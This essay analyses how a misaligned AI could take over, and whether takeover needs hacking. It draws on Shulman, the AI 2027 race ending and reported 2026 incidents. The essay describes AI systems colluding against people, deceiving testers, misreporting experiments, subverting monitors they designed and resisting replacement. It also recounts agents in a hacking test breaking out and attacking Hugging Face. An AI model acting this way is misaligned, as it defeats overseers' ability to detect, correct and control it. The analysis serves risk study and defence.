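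Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, who both worked on Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, debated in July 2025 whether misaligned AIs would work together against people. They were commenting on Kokotajlo's post *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), about whether people could defend themselves in a scenario where misaligned AI wins. Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and share the gains. Davidson asked why they would side with each other instead of with some group of people, since a single AI that switched sides could expose all the others, and people could openly offer it a reward.

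Finnveden favours offering such rewards but doubts that they would reliably prevent a takeover. The AI systems would probably find some way to communicate. People would be unlikely to credibly offer a large share of all future resources. If the AI systems were far more capable than people and accused one another, people might be unable to judge which were telling the truth.

Davidson replied that talking to each other would only put the AI systems on a par with people, who can also talk to the AI systems. People also have courts and a reputation for keeping contracts, whereas AI systems plotting together would have to trust each other while planning to lie and break the law. Revolutionaries often turn on each other for this reason. An AI might also settle for a small share of resources if it valued extra resources less the more it had.

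Their disagreement fits into a simple inequality. Suppose *n* AI systems would divide the world equally if their plot succeeded, which has a chance *s*. People offer a share *d* to one that informs on the rest, and it thinks there is a chance *t* that they will keep their word. An AI that just wants as much as possible will inform if

*t* × *d* > *s* / *n*

If three plotters would share the world equally and have a 60% chance of success, staying in the plot is worth 20% of the world to each of them. One commenter, GideonF, suggested that people might offer an informer 80%. If the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that people will keep that promise, the offer is worth 40%, so it should inform. An offer of 1% would be too small even if the AI were certain to receive it. But an AI that would be almost fully satisfied with 1% should inform if it thinks people are more likely to keep their promise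 than the plot is to succeed.

Finnveden thought the chance that people would make such offers was below 50%, even if the offers would work. He also expected the plotters to make sure each of them kept some bargaining power after the takeover, so that they wouldn't have to rely on promises. If that turned out to be very difficult, he would consider a joint takeover meaningfully less likely. Davidson accepted that people might fail to make deals that a superintelligence would manage, but said a few people could make a credible offer without everyone's agreement. Finnveden answered that a few people can't easily give an AI lasting legal rights, though an AI with modest wants might be happy with "a big bitcoin wallet".

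Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, rejected the whole idea, arguing that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence, that it would betray them once they were no longer useful, and that any tool it gave them to check its honesty would contain a trap.

That objection is strong against an AI far beyond human understanding, but weaker against one that is only somewhat more capable than people and still runs on their computers. People might be able to confirm what such an informer told them. Davidson gave two examples of evidence they could understand, which were an AI's attempt to copy out its own weights and experiments showing that it had withheld a correct answer it knew.

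Competition authorities in the US and Europe use a similar method against companies that secretly fix prices. The first company to confess escapes its fine, so each has to worry that another will confess first. This method would work less well on copies of one model, or on models from different companies that had ended up with the same aims. A model would have no reason to inform on its rivals if it expected them to achieve its own aims.

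## Do these routes depend on a hidden act of hacking?

An AI that advises a minister, manages a fund or plots with other AI systems runs on computers that people monitor, and they can retrain it if they dislike what they see. Carl Shulman therefore thinks an AI has to defeat the software that trains and monitors it before it can do anything openly hostile. If hacking is the only way to do that, even a takeover that looks peaceful would involve hacking.

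### Shulman's argument

In the 2023 interview with Patel, Shulman works backwards from the end of a takeover. Suppose AI-controlled robots are shooting people. Developers train an AI by scoring its behaviour and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anyone scoring these robots would give them very low scores, and the training would make them stop. If they are still shooting, the training must have failed earlier.

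People control an AI with programs that run on ordinary computers. One program adjusts the weights, another limits what the AI can do on the internet, and others may one day read its thoughts well enough to catch it lying. An AI that took over those computers could change all these programs. It could then take "blatantly hostile" steps, and nobody would correct it.

Shulman thinks people could lose control at this point and not find out until much later. They would get reassuring reports, believe they had solved alignment, and keep giving the AI more computers, factories and robots. The AI wouldn't need to escape. Only a few giant data centres could run it, and these are easy to find, so it might do best to stay where it was and let people supply everything it needed.

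An AI that hasn't defeated the controls would find it very hard to conspire. Human plotters can say what they like in private, but an AI has to perform well wherever people might be scoring it. If people ask it for a plan to suppress a robot rebellion, it has to write one that looks good to them. People can also stage situations that would tempt a disloyal AI to reveal itself. Shulman thinks no human coup has ever faced comparable obstacles.

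A break-in could improve such an AI's chance of going undetected. In an invented example, a company stages 500 tests, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing a misaligned AI. The AI has a 0.7% chance of passing them all, but if it takes over the testing software after 50 tests, its chance of avoiding exposure is 61%. Real tests resemble one another, so an AI that passes one will probably pass many of the others. That makes the true gap smaller, but the AI would still have good reason to want the testing to end early.

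Shulman also thinks that computer security is much worse than physical security, so the controls are vulnerable. Developers have become more worried about this since 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. It added that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models improve.

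Even so, Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at only one in four or one in five. That estimate left out futures in which people voluntarily let AI systems run society. His argument about the controls doesn't cover those futures either, because if people lose control gradually, no AI needs to do anything its trainers would punish.

### How the controls could fail without a break-in

Shulman argues convincingly that the controls must have stopped working by the time an AI can get away with open hostility, but they could stop working without anyone hacking them.

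Training can correct only what an AI does, so an AI that behaves perfectly until it commands an army, as in Greenblatt's story, gives its trainers nothing to punish. Its first hostile act might be to ignore an order, and a low score for that would come too late if its robots were already guarding the data centre. Shulman describes this ending too, although in his version the AI has secretly taken over the servers beforehand. Taking over the servers first isn't necessary for the refusal, but it would mainly make waiting safer, because without it the AI has to pass every test, keep its aims through years of retraining, and avoid being replaced by a model that doesn't share them.

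Developers notice and correct some bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's tests hadn't covered. Staff noticed this during limited internal use, and OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring limited access, the company wrote new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring that follows a whole task. This supports Shulman's view that people would train away misbehaviour they could see. But OpenAI found the problem because the model misbehaved while people were watching, which a patient AI would try to avoid.

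An AI can also deceive its supervisors without gaining unauthorized access to any system. If it reports a failed experiment as a success and whoever scores its work believes the report, training rewards the lie, even though all the software is working as intended. Deception is harder where people can easily check the facts. It could help an AI prepare for a takeover, but it wouldn't protect the AI once it attacked openly, such as by having robots shoot in the street, because people would see the violence for themselves.

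A company might put the AI in charge of the controls. Shulman partly allows for this, since he says an AI could plant weaknesses when a company employs it to design the next generation of AI or the systems they run on. Patel's example was Ken Thompson, who helped create Unix and used his Turing Award lecture to show how the author of basic software could hide a way in for himself, which defending only against outsiders does little to prevent. By the definitions used here, planting a weakness in code the AI was asked to write is misuse of granted access, while using that weakness later to get in is hacking.

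Companies already automate much of their monitoring. OpenAI uses automated systems to follow its models' reasoning and tool use in real time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. People could hardly read it all themselves, and an automated monitor can be separate from the model it watches. But Shulman points out that using one AI to police another works only if they don't both want a takeover. If they do, the monitor can fail to report what it sees.

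Finally, some AI systems may run unsupervised, so they can misbehave without anyone training the behaviour away. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An unsupervised AI would still need a lot of resources to take over, and people usually watch their most valuable systems more closely.

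Of these possibilities, having the AI run the monitoring is the closest substitute for a hack. An AI that only waits or lies could still fail a test or be replaced by a newer model. If it also helped design the tests and train the newer model, it could use the access people had given it to protect itself from both outcomes.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

A detailed story makes it easier to see where a takeover would need hacking. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) is one such story, about a fictional US company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In one of its two endings, called "race", AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030.

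In February 2027 Chinese intelligence steals the weights of an OpenBrain model called Agent-2, which speeds up DeepCent's research. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and runs 300,000 copies of it. Agent-4's training rewarded success, but rewarded honesty only where people could check it. Its goals have ended up being to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown.

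In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 stays in its data centre because OpenBrain will trust it with more and let it design its successor as long as it seems aligned, while people would probably notice an escape sooner or later. A footnote gives some reasons why this might be wrong. For example, Agent-4 might find it too hard to build a loyal successor, or might think that getting caught would do it little harm.

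An AI that tried to escape by hacking would risk failing. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) estimated how likely OpenBrain's best AI would be to succeed.

| What the AI would try to do | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Run work that nobody monitors, which people couldn't stop without shutting the computers down | 30% | 80% |
| Control a whole cluster, including its off switch | 10% | 50% |
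| Copy itself to computers elsewhere | 4% | 30% |

These figures are rough and rest partly on a poll of about ten people at a security workshop. But if they are even roughly right, an AI that expected to win by waiting would be foolish to try to escape in the autumn of 2027.

OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity because Agent-4 is a superhuman hacker and the company fears Chinese spies. Some copies watch the network for intruders, while others look for weaknesses and fix them. An older model, Agent-3, still checks Agent-4's code and finds circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. A whistleblower leaks the evidence to the press, and the government joins company leaders on an Oversight Committee. With DeepCent only two months behind, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs go away.

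Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain. Research on making a successor loyal to Agent-4 looks much like the safety research OpenBrain asked for, so Agent-4 does most of it openly. For the rest, *AI 2027* mentions concealment and "perhaps even hacking in some cases", but adds that Agent-4 might be able to hide enough without hacking.

In November OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally. Agent-4, one of its monitors, conspires with it, and Agent-5 designs much of the monitoring system itself. Agent-5 gives the committee convincing but subtly flawed evidence that it is safe, and gets more autonomy. By December it advises cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress, most of whom talk to it for hours every day. It trades favours and mostly follows the rules. It could attempt a coup but doesn't, because people could probably still switch it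 off.

In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while in Beijing the Chinese AI makes the same argument about the US. The two systems have secretly agreed to support each other against people. Both governments set up special zones where AI runs factories that make a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two countries make peace and replace both systems with a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1, which secretly serves the aims of the AIs that designed it. It waits until it no longer needs people, and in mid-2030 it kills them with biological weapons and drones.

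### Which steps would perfect security prevent?

Even if no human or AI could ever get more access to a computer system than its owner allowed, people could still give access to an AI that didn't deserve it.

| Step | Main means | If nobody could hack anything |
|---|---|---|
| China steals Agent-2 | Hacking, by people | It fails |
| Agent-4 stays in its data centre and seems loyal | Deception | No change |
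| OpenBrain puts it in charge of cybersecurity | Lawful authority | OpenBrain would have less reason to |
| The committee votes to keep using it | Lawful authority, helped by deception | The vote might go the other way |
| It makes Agent-5 loyal to itself | Misuse of granted access, deception, perhaps hacking | Harder, but probably still possible |
| Agent-5 wins trust and wider deployment | Persuasion and deception | Little change |
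| It defeats the monitoring | Misuse of granted access, perhaps hacking | Possible if it still designs the monitoring |
| The US and China build robots and weapons for AI to run | Deception, then lawful authority | Little change |
| Consensus-1 kills almost everyone | Force | No change |

The clearest hack in the story is the theft of Agent-2 by humans. Dean expects China to stay about six months behind until the theft, and by the time of the vote DeepCent is only two months behind. With a longer lead, OpenBrain could have paused without expecting to lose the race. Two votes would have been enough to change the decision, since the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down in the story's other ending. Even perfect computer security might not have preserved the whole lead. Dean notes that about 1,000 employees could probably reproduce important research ideas from memory, and a spy can pass those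 on in conversation.

In that other ending, OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from one another and questions them separately. They contradict each other, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, even though it is just as good at hacking as in the race ending. But Kokotajlo and colleagues chose to write it that way. A forum post, *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, considers a version in which Agent-4 finds out about the plan to replace it and escapes, though its author isn't trying to work out what is most plausible.

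Perfect security would also remove the need for an AI with superhuman hacking skills to defend a company's systems. Real security needs constant maintenance, though, and the most capable AI may be the best at maintaining it. Dean expects that AI may write most security code once it is far better than people at cybersecurity. A company trying to keep intruders out could therefore give a misaligned AI the access it needed.

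The subversion of the monitoring system is the hardest step to classify, because *AI 2027* doesn't explain how Agent-5 does it. At first the data centre "hasn't yet been compromised", and people can still read all the code, though they can't understand it. By mid-2028 Agent-5 has completely subverted the monitoring. It wouldn't have had to hack anything if it used only the access it had as the system's designer. If OpenBrain had let only people and a separate, trustworthy AI work on the monitoring, Agent-5 would probably have had to break in.

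The story also includes some hacking that the takeover doesn't need. Copies of Agent-5 on secure government computers have hidden ways to pass secrets to the other copies, which counts as hacking because the government never allowed it. Without those secrets, Agent-5 would know less about the government but would still be advising it. Agent-5 also offers to carry out cyberattacks on China. If it couldn't, it could still design weapons and profitable products.

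Most of the remaining steps require only that people trust the AI. The summary of *AI 2027* describes people who "voluntarily give autonomy to seemingly aligned AIs", and adds that these people wanted to deploy the AI more widely anyway. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately avoid claiming that a superintelligent AI could persuade anyone of anything. They think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

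The AI needs force only at the end, and by then people have built the factories and robots for it. This suggests an answer to Shulman, who says the controls must fail before the AI turns openly hostile. They do, but they could fail mainly because people let the AI design them.

### How much can a story show?

*AI 2027* shows that these steps fit together, but not that they are likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues tested their ideas in about 25 tabletop exercises and got feedback from more than 100 people, which should have caught many of the obvious mistakes. But adding vivid details makes a story feel more probable even though it makes that exact story less likely.

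If the race ending needs seven things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all seven is 21%. At 60% each, it is less than 3%. The chance of some kind of takeover could be much higher, since an AI that failed at one step might find another way. Shulman argues that such stories are still worth writing because, if something is fairly likely, people should be able to describe roughly how it could happen. Failing to come up with any believable story would therefore be evidence against a takeover, though having one is weaker evidence for a takeover, because people can also write believable stories about unlikely events.

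Kokotajlo and colleagues call their project an "impossible task" and compare it to predicting the course of a third world war. They consider the part up to 2026 much better grounded than the rest, and think progress in 2027 could be about five times faster or slower than in their story. They say that predicting the strategy of an AI more capable than people is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They also say they aren't particularly attached to this scenario and explored many others while writing it. Vitalik Buterin doubts that people would be as defenceless as they are in the story.

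A change to the forecasting model in July 2025 delayed the expected arrival of a superhuman AI coder by 1.5 years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then moved the forecasts slightly earlier. These changes affect estimates of how long people have to prepare, but the same steps could follow in the same order ten years later.

There is little evidence about how often an AI would behave like Agent-4. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a very low but not negligible risk of misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Those models were far less capable than Agent-4, and nobody had let them design their successors with as little supervision as Agent-4 had.

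### What each route needs

The four routes have different requirements, and some have to be split into versions that depend on hacking to different degrees.

| Route | The least it needs | When it would need hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Handover by drift | Neither hacking nor misuse | Never |
| Handover to an AI that waits | Misuse of the access people give it | If people kept it away from training and monitoring |
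| Legal wealth | Neither while it serves its owners, but misuse if it steers their money towards its own aims | If it had to move money out of its owners' reach |
| Persuasion and human allies | Neither, if its allies act within their own authority | If it needed access that no ally could give it |
| Conflict: an arms race | Misuse of the weapons people let it run | If armies kept AI out of command |
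| Conflict: a bargain with a country that has fallen behind | Somebody who leaks or releases the AI | If nobody did |
| Conflict: a coalition | Allies and a very large technical advantage | If its opponents were too strong to fight without disabling their systems first |

Of these routes, the bargain still depends most on hacking. A leak of the weights could make the hack unnecessary, though an employee who copied them without permission would be misusing access.

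An AI could start to gain wealth legally and persuade people without hacking or misuse, but that wouldn't be enough for a takeover. A rich AI with many admirers still depends on people who could tax it, switch it off or change their minds. To escape their control, it would probably have to use its money, allies or authority in a way they would have forbidden if they had understood it. That decisive step could be a misuse of granted access, even if everything before it was honest.

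Drift is the exception, because people or their institutions really do make the decisions that lead them to lose control. This may be why drift is the slowest route and the one people have the most chances to stop.

Misuse of granted access therefore matters more than hacking in the routes where an AI deliberately seizes power, as long as people are willing to grant that access. If they kept AI systems away from training, monitoring and weapons, a misaligned AI would have to break in or find someone to help it. Taking over without Shulman's hidden hack would then be much harder, and the outcome would depend far more on how well the AI could hack.

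## Which takeover arguments weaken if cyber offence proves hard?

Cyber offence, the ability to hack defended systems, could prove hard even for a very capable AI. That would greatly weaken some takeover arguments and barely affect others. The question concerns the future, because AI systems in late 2026 are very good at hacking.

### What "hard" could mean

Hacking could be hard because software has few flaws left, because defenders notice intrusions quickly, or because intruders can't keep control for long. Each would stop a different kind of attack. If an AI copies itself to outside computers, detecting the copying an hour later is too late, so defenders need software with few flaws. If it wants to run unmonitored work for months, quick detection is enough, because people can shut the work down. If it crashes a rival's data centre, it gains little if the rival can restore everything from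 backups the next morning.

It also matters where hacking is hard. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of getting into any one of 1,000 companies, and these chances are independent. If it only wants money or some servers, any of the companies will do, and it will almost certainly get into at least one. But if it has to get into its own developer's monitoring system, its chance is only 1%. Very good security at a few AI companies could therefore protect the controls on AI even if theft elsewhere were still easy.

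### Offence and defence in 2026

In June 2026 intelligence agencies warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems were months rather than years away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In July OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

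OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents combined several previously unknown flaws. On July 5 the company's security team began shutting the agents out of an internal service they had hacked, but by July 8 the agents had internet access again. OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It made the connection on July 20, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Once people understood what was happening, they could stop the test runs and quarantine the weights of the model mainly responsible. So the agents didn't keep control for long after people noticed, but unknown flaws and slow detection had already let them get very far.

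In September OpenAI said its next major model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for hacking, and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

AI has also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and shows who sent it. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview in July to significantly weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack didn't affect any system in use. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found more serious weaknesses, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These pose no immediate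 threat to the public, and the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

The same abilities help defenders. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities that were fixed in a single release of the Firefox browser. An older model had led to only 22 such fixes two versions earlier. Mozilla concluded that defenders finally had a chance to win decisively. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, provided that defenders can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly.

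Developers often can't fix software flaws as fast as AI finds them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company and about 50 partners had used an AI model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, and that the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and fixing them. According to figures from Anthropic's dashboard quoted by Openwall (2026), the company had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects by May 22 and knew of fixes for only 97, about 6%. A later version of the dashboard put the number of fixes at 421, but VulnCheck, a security company, could find only 202 in the accompanying list.

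Commercial software has a similar backlog. Microsoft's November update fixed roughly 1,093 flaws, the second month in a row with more than 1,000, according to myITforum's *Patching under AI pressure* (2026). Attackers can also learn from every fix where the flaw was. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google discovered an AI tool that turns fixes into attacks, which puts anyone who is slow to update in more danger. One response is to block attacks before a fix is ready. OpenAI and Cisco have released a free tool that does this for Linux, using shields written by AI, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool* (2026).

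The evidence from 2026 suggests that some systems will become hard to hack long before others. A browser that updates itself could soon have few flaws that anyone can find, while a hospital may run the same equipment for 15 years.

### Why defence might win in the end

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Buterin argues that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favours defence. He accepts that attackers will find many bugs if they alone have a superintelligent bug finder. But once everyone has one, he expects developers to find and fix bugs before release, leaving attackers nothing to find. He also points to falling bug rates in carefully written code, and to sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it does less damage. The bug rates are weak evidence because they come from a survey by an AI research tool, and Buterin says he is more optimistic than most very smart people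 in cybersecurity.

His argument depends on defenders having AI about as good as the attacker's. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the developer uses AI to find and fix 98 of them. An attacker with the same AI finds nothing, because it misses the same two, but an attacker whose AI can find 99 has a way in. In takeover stories, the misaligned AI is usually the best one in the world.

Buterin expects some bugs to survive because people's intentions are complicated and it is hard to specify exactly what a program should do. He expects others to survive in software where security isn't critical, because companies will prefer extra features. He thinks neither kind would let an attacker take over the systems that keep people alive. If 100 million superintelligent AI copies can't write code that prevents such a takeover, he argues, then superintelligence is far less powerful than *AI 2027* assumes.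 But the first kind of bug may matter more than he allows, because an AI with permissions that nobody thought through can misuse them even if the code has no mistakes.

The most ambitious way to eliminate flaws is formal verification. Programmers write down precisely what the code must do, and then prove mathematically that it always does it, even in cases nobody thought to test. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, mentions a verified operating system kernel and a verified compiler, but notes that research projects still do most of this work. The main obstacles are missing tools, high costs and slow adoption, according to Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*

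AI is already reducing the work of proving code correct. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a system in which AI helps prove that real cryptographic code is correct, and the program Lean checks every proof. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports that the company has released verified code for two standard algorithms, one of them designed to resist quantum computers, and uses AI agents to write proofs.

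Machine-checked proofs are especially useful if the AI might be misaligned, because the checker rejects a wrong proof no matter who wrote it. But people still have to make sure that the proof proves the right thing. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Lean's creator, de Moura, imagines an AI that rewrites a program for secure internet connections. The new code passes every test, but its running time depends slightly on the secret key, which could give the key away. Trying to prove that the timing reveals nothing about the key would expose the problem, but somebody has to think of asking for that proof. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) adds that it often takes human experts to check whether a theorem states what people need. And proving that a program carries out an encryption method correctly doesn't help if the method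 itself is weak, which is the kind of problem Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December.

Thane Ruthenis, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post about Buterin's essay, thinks a superintelligence would get around these defences by exploiting bugs in the checker or in human understanding. That is hard to rule out, and it is a reason to keep the checker small enough for people to examine and to verify only the most important code. In May 2026 Buterin recommended something similar, a highly secure core with less important parts confined around it, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*.

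### Secure computers and an AI with an army

Buterin's essay is mainly about the end of *AI 2027*, where a single AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons and drones. He thinks defences such as air filters and rapid virus detection could make this attack fail, but only under three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and they must not all answer to that AI. The AI must be unable to hack everyone else's defences at once. And it must not control what people read so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. Good computer security meets only the second condition.

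Kokotajlo agrees that such defences might prevent a sudden, total victory, but he doesn't agree that they would stop the AI from winning a war. Even if a superintelligence couldn't hack France's power grid, France would still have to beat an enormous force of robots and drones made in the US and China. In the story, those countries' governments built that force and let AI run it, so the AI doesn't need to hack the weapons.

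In the same discussion, Finnveden suggested buying military AI from several companies, as Forethought recommends. Kokotajlo thinks the US could do this but wouldn't, because it would slow the country down in its race with China and because leaders would by then have decided that their AI was aligned.

It is also unclear who would build the defences. Kokotajlo expects the leading company's AI to eliminate rivals without hacking, by arranging a merger or selling better products. He fears that an aligned AI that survived elsewhere would lose if it were six months behind. Tom Davidson replied that six months seems fine because broad physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. Davidson's point is stronger for air filters than for software, where the more capable AI only has to find one flaw the defenders missed.

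Abram Demski, another commenter, raised the more basic problem that the defensive technology would itself come from AI. If all the best AI systems were working together against people, they could fail to invent whatever would stop them, or make a poor version of it. Davidson proposed a test in which people would ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and get a separate list from human experts. A great idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be evidence of misalignment, and people could then train the AI not to hold back. Davidson doubted that a company would make this much effort.

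Kokotajlo answered that the AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it. Some people would become suspicious, but they couldn't convince enough others, since an AI with bad intentions would look much like one with slightly odd priorities. Davidson's test would still make it harder for the AI to hide ideas that human experts could think of, but it wouldn't reveal that the AI was withholding ideas no human would have had, which might be the ones people needed most.

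### Which arguments lose the most?

The table ranks the main takeover arguments by how much each would weaken if hacking became hard for every AI at every important target.

| Argument | Loss | What the AI could no longer do | What would be left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape and self-copying | Very large | Break out of its developer's computers | People who leak or release its weights |
| Early takeover by a moderately capable AI | Very large | Use hacking to make up for its other weaknesses | Little, unless people trust it early |
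| Theft of money and computing power | Large | Get funds and servers within days | Earning and renting, which take longer |
| Disabling rival projects | Large | Crash or corrupt their systems | Mergers, lobbying and better products |
| A bargain with a country that has fallen behind | Medium | Leave its developer by itself, or offer stolen secrets | The same offer from an AI that somebody leaked |
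| Coups | Medium | Spy on opponents and seize their weapons | AI that armies buy and that obeys the plotters |
| Legal wealth, persuasion and human allies | Small | Read private files about the people it deals with | What people tell it, and what it can pay for |
| Handover to an AI that waits | Small | Get past controls that people keep out of its hands | All the access that people give it |
| Gradual disempowerment | None | Nothing, since no AI needs to hack | The whole argument |

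The escape argument weakens so much because, without hacking, an AI would depend on an employee to leak its weights. It might persuade someone to do so, but it couldn't choose the timing as it could with an attack on a server. The theft argument weakens slightly less because an AI could make money legally instead, partly by itself. That would be far slower, though. Thieves took $624 million from the Ronin network, and $10 million earned legally would take about six years to reach that amount even if it doubled every year.

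The argument that a takeover could come early weakens if hacking is hard. An AI doesn't have to be better than people at everything if one skill lets it acquire the others, and hacking is a good candidate because an AI can do it from inside a data centre, without a factory or laboratory. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in the same year that others lost money in all 15 of the real companies they started. An AI with such uneven abilities might use hacking to steal money and computing power, use them to improve itself, and only later become good at business or politics. If it couldn't hack, it would have to stay under human control until its other abilities caught up, which would give people more time to find out whether it was misaligned.

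The bargain and coup arguments fall between those that weaken most and those that weaken least, for different reasons. The bargain still needs somebody to leak the AI, while a coup can succeed without hacking if the army's AI already obeys the plotters. But without hacking, the plotters can't read their opponents' messages, so they have to guess who will resist, and they can't switch off the weapons of units that stay loyal to the government.

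Handover is among the arguments that weaken least, because an AI that people trust can ask for what it wants. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by someone who worked on the scenario, describes how superintelligent AI systems would get the money, government support and factories for an industrial build-up. Investors would want a share of the profits, and a government racing against China would be afraid to delay. The AI company could also buy a carmaker, since OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than all US car companies combined, excluding Tesla. The author doubts that the robots could arrive as fast as they do in the story, but better computer security wouldn't slow them down.

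### Substitutes and complete routes

An argument can have a substitute for every act of hacking and still depend heavily on hacking. Suppose a takeover requires an AI to do three jobs, such as escaping supervision, getting computing power and disabling a rival. It has a 50% chance of doing each job by hacking and, independently, a 40% chance of doing it some other way. It fails at a job only if both methods fail, so its chance of doing any one job is

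1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%

With hacking, the AI has a 70% chance of doing each job, so its chance of doing all three is 0.7³, or 34%. Without hacking, its chance of doing each job falls to 40%, and its chance of doing all three falls to 0.4³, or 6%. The chance of doing all three falls proportionally more because it is the product of the three separate chances.

Now add a separate 20% chance that people hand the AI so much authority that all three jobs are done at once. The AI then fails only if the handover doesn't happen and it also fails at one of the jobs. If *v* is the chance of handover, *a* the chance of doing a job by hacking and *b* the chance of doing it another way, the chance of takeover is

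1 − (1 − *v*) × (1 − (*a* + *b* − *a* × *b*)³)

| | Hacking works 50% of the time | Hacking works 20% of the time | Hacking never works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three jobs, with no chance of handover | 34% | 14% | 6% |
| The same jobs, plus a 20% chance of handover | 47% | 31% | 25% |

When hacking stops working, the AI's chance of takeover falls by more than four fifths if handover is not an option, and by a bit less than half if it is. A complete alternative route protects the argument better than substitutes for individual jobs, because the route has to work only once, while the substitutes all have to work in the same attempt. For substitutes alone to give a 25% chance of takeover, each would need a 63% chance of success instead of 40%.

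The invented figures also assume that the substitutes succeed or fail independently, which may be wrong. People's trust in an AI could make it easier for the AI to avoid supervision, get computing power and win an argument about a rival. If the three substitutes always succeeded or failed together, the chance of takeover without hacking would be 40% instead of 6%, even with no separate handover.

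If hacking proves hard, someone who thinks takeover is likely mainly because AI will hack past every obstacle should become much less worried, but someone who expects people to hand control to AI has little reason to change their mind.

### How secure computers could make other routes more likely

In the first example, the AI can try everything, but a failed hack could expose it and end any chance of a handover. Suppose failure at the three jobs always has this effect. An AI that can hack then has a 34% chance of takeover if it tries them and a 20% chance if it waits for people to hand it authority, so it should try. If it can't hack, trying gives it only a 6% chance, so it should wait. Losing the ability to hack therefore lowers the chance of takeover from 34% to 20%, a much smaller drop than in the first example.

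People would also get fewer warnings. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs and began isolating its test systems more strictly. An AI that used only lawful means would give a company no comparable reason to do so. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and suggests that it might be the last one people get.

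*My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicted that hacking would be one of the first AI skills to alarm governments, probably before biological weapons did, so some regulation might be in place by the time AI could make such weapons. If hacking had been hard from the start, governments might have had little reason to act until AI became dangerous in some other way. The events of 2026 have already alarmed them, so the remaining danger is that they relax once computers become secure, even though secure computers are not evidence that their AI systems are aligned.

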